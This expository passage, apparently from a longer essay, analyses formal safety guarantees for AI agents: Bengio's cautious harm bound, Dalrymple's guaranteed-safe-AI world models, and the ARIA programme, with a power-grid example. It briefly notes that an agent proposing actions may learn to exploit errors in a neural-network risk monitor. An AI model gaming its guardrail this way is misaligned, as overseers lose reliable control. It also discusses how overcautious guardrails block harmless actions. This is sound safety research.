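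Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the agent can use only the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. On the grid, this would select the wrong theory, whose product is about 2.5%, over the right one, whose product is about 0.2%. The proof requires the theories to make different predictions about the data, and on the grid they don't. The theorem for the cautious rule doesn't require this, so it can handle confounding that no amount of observation would resolve.

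It can also handle some faults in how people record harm. Suppose one theory predicts whether the hospital loses power, and another predicts whether its meter reports a loss. They agree as long as the meter works, so the data can't distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If tampering with the meter is a harm under the first theory, the agent can avoid it even if it has never happened before.

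### The price of caution

To test the rule, Bengio and colleagues simulated a ten-armed slot machine that exploded if it paid out too much. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average payout of each arm, so the agent started with 1,024 equally probable theories. The agent could play up to 25 times, and a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high.

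With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few arms and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem explains part of this result. The true theory's starting probability was 1/1,024, so 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the agent can hardly act. For α above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. The rule still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, the rule usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

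A larger set of theories is more likely to contain the true one, but it also blocks more harmless actions. Suppose each theory wrongly predicts harm from 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others. With 50 theories, 61% of harmless actions pass all of them, while with 1,000 theories only about one in 23,000 does. Refusing to act can also cause harm, for example when the refused action is an urgent repair.

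The bound also depends on the true theory being in the set of candidate theories. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that checking this for an agent with open-ended tasks means checking that its world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that an agent smaller than its world can't hold an exactly true theory of it.

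Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the set contains no true theory, belief still settles on the theories that best fit the data. This result gives no protection here, because the theory without feeder tests fits the records perfectly. A wrong theory might still predict enough harm to stop a dangerous action, but the theorem doesn't ensure that one will.

The paper lists six unsolved problems, including how to compute the probabilities efficiently and how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into a variable. Another is that if a neural network estimates the risk, the agent proposing actions may learn to find cases where the network is wrong.

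### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the AI meets the specification in that model. Their definition requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to safety. This makes the hardest conditions of the safeguard argument a requirement that engineers must meet. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

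| Level | World model | Example on the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | A scheduler trained on past decisions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's grid |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | A program that proposes causal graphs and gives enough weight to the engineers' own |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A graph in which engineers have checked every table |
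| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physics | Circuit equations with a proof of their accuracy |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the program never orders two lines out at once |

Where a model can't be exact, it should include more possible outcomes than can really happen. An engineer who couldn't rule out a direct path from the line to the hospital would assume that taking the line out always cuts the hospital's power. This assumption would have prevented the accident on a test day, but it would also have stopped all maintenance until somebody checked. The approach works only if someone has thought to put the hospital in the model.

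Perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to predict every harm, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that those laws alone don't supply. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that, for reasons like this, we can expect at most guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

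Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing, among other things, that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. This bound allows for model error, but ε must be very small for the bound to stay high over many steps. If each step is a day and ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 69% after a year and 3% after ten years.

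One argument for such models is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. This is reasonable for deliberate harm but much weaker for accidents. A program needs to foresee only the effects that matter to its goal, while a safeguard has to foresee every effect that matters to anyone the program might hurt. For example, a program can balance a power grid for years without predicting anything about feeder tests.

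Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer who reads the graph may notice that the hospital has only one incoming arrow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly lists such world models as a research priority that could allow precise reasoning about an AI's effects, while noting that they "remain challenging to construct".

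The largest public effort on this approach has since narrowed its focus. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team to develop the machine-learning side because general progress in AI seemed likely to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a revised plan from May 2026 that concentrates on cybersecurity and on software tools for producing guarantees. Balancing an energy grid remains on its list of possible demonstrations. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

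Software is a sensible place to start because its mechanisms are written down and an engineer can model a program almost exactly. For the same reason, success with software would be little evidence that anyone can build an adequate model of a hospital, a city or an economy.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The harm bound is a possible guardrail within that programme. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that people could easily give such a system goals by building other software around it, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. Its safety would then depend on how they deployed it as well as on its training.

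### Long horizons

Some effects are too far off to predict even if the graph includes every variable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast starts at 0.1 °C and doubles every two days. After 12 days it is 6.4 °C, too large to tell a hot day from a mild one. Halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days, and cutting it a thousandfold extends it by about 20.

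An agent can often do without such detail. The program can't predict whether a particular day next year will be hot, but it can still use the 30% probability of heat. Maintenance today will slightly disturb the air and so eventually change which days are hot, but we have no reason to expect it to change the number of hot days.

Those reshuffled days cause a problem for the counterfactual definition of harm, which doesn't let benefits cancel harms. Suppose the weather on some distant day is effectively a new draw under each plan. With the line in service, the chance of an overload under a given plan but not under the other is 0.074 × 0.926 = 6.9%. Any action would then cause about 69 overloads over 1,000 distant days and prevent about as many, so an agent that weighs harm more heavily than benefit could never act.

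Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill made a similar point about human ethics in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Even a short drive changes the timing of other people's lives, which affects who later dies in accidents. For the grid, the practical answer is to draw no arrow from maintenance to the weather, so that both plans face the same hot days. This deliberately omits a real causal path, which is reasonable when the path's effects are as likely to be good as bad.

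People's reactions to an improvement rarely offset it exactly. Suppose better maintenance halves a hospital's outside power cuts, from four a year to two. Its backup generator fails 5% of the time, so at first expected full blackouts fall from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But managers who see fewer power cuts may spend less on the generator. If its failure rate rises to 20% over the following years, the hospital can expect 0.4 blackouts a year, twice as many as before the improvement. A one-year trial would show only the initial fall in blackouts, because the generator becomes less reliable later.

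Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing human behaviour as a set of possible responses, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. The modeller then doesn't have to predict what people will do. But if the set includes every physically possible response, no plan would pass, because somebody could always react to maintenance with sabotage. If it includes only responses that seem reasonable, the modeller has to foresee that people might neglect the generator.

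In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which actions are right. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary actions also affect who will be born, if only by changing when people meet, and each new person affects others in turn, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

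A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no evidence that either is more likely to. Lenman answers that a lack of evidence doesn't justify assigning equal probabilities. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends the reply for cases like the bandit's, but thinks a harder problem remains when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. A new power line, for example, prevents blackouts but may also attract factories that eventually overload the grid. These effects don't cancel by symmetry, and we may not know which is larger.

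Lenman's argument is a problem for a safeguard only if the safeguard is supposed to judge an action by everything that will ever follow. A program can warn that an order could black out 100 towns this month without knowing who will be born in 2200. But a short forecast will also miss slow harms like the loss of ozone, which took decades to appear and will take decades more to repair. If people can undo an action, the agent can forecast a short period, watch what happens and stop if the results are bad. This doesn't work for actions that people can't undo, because observing the results later can't make up for a causal path that the model left out.
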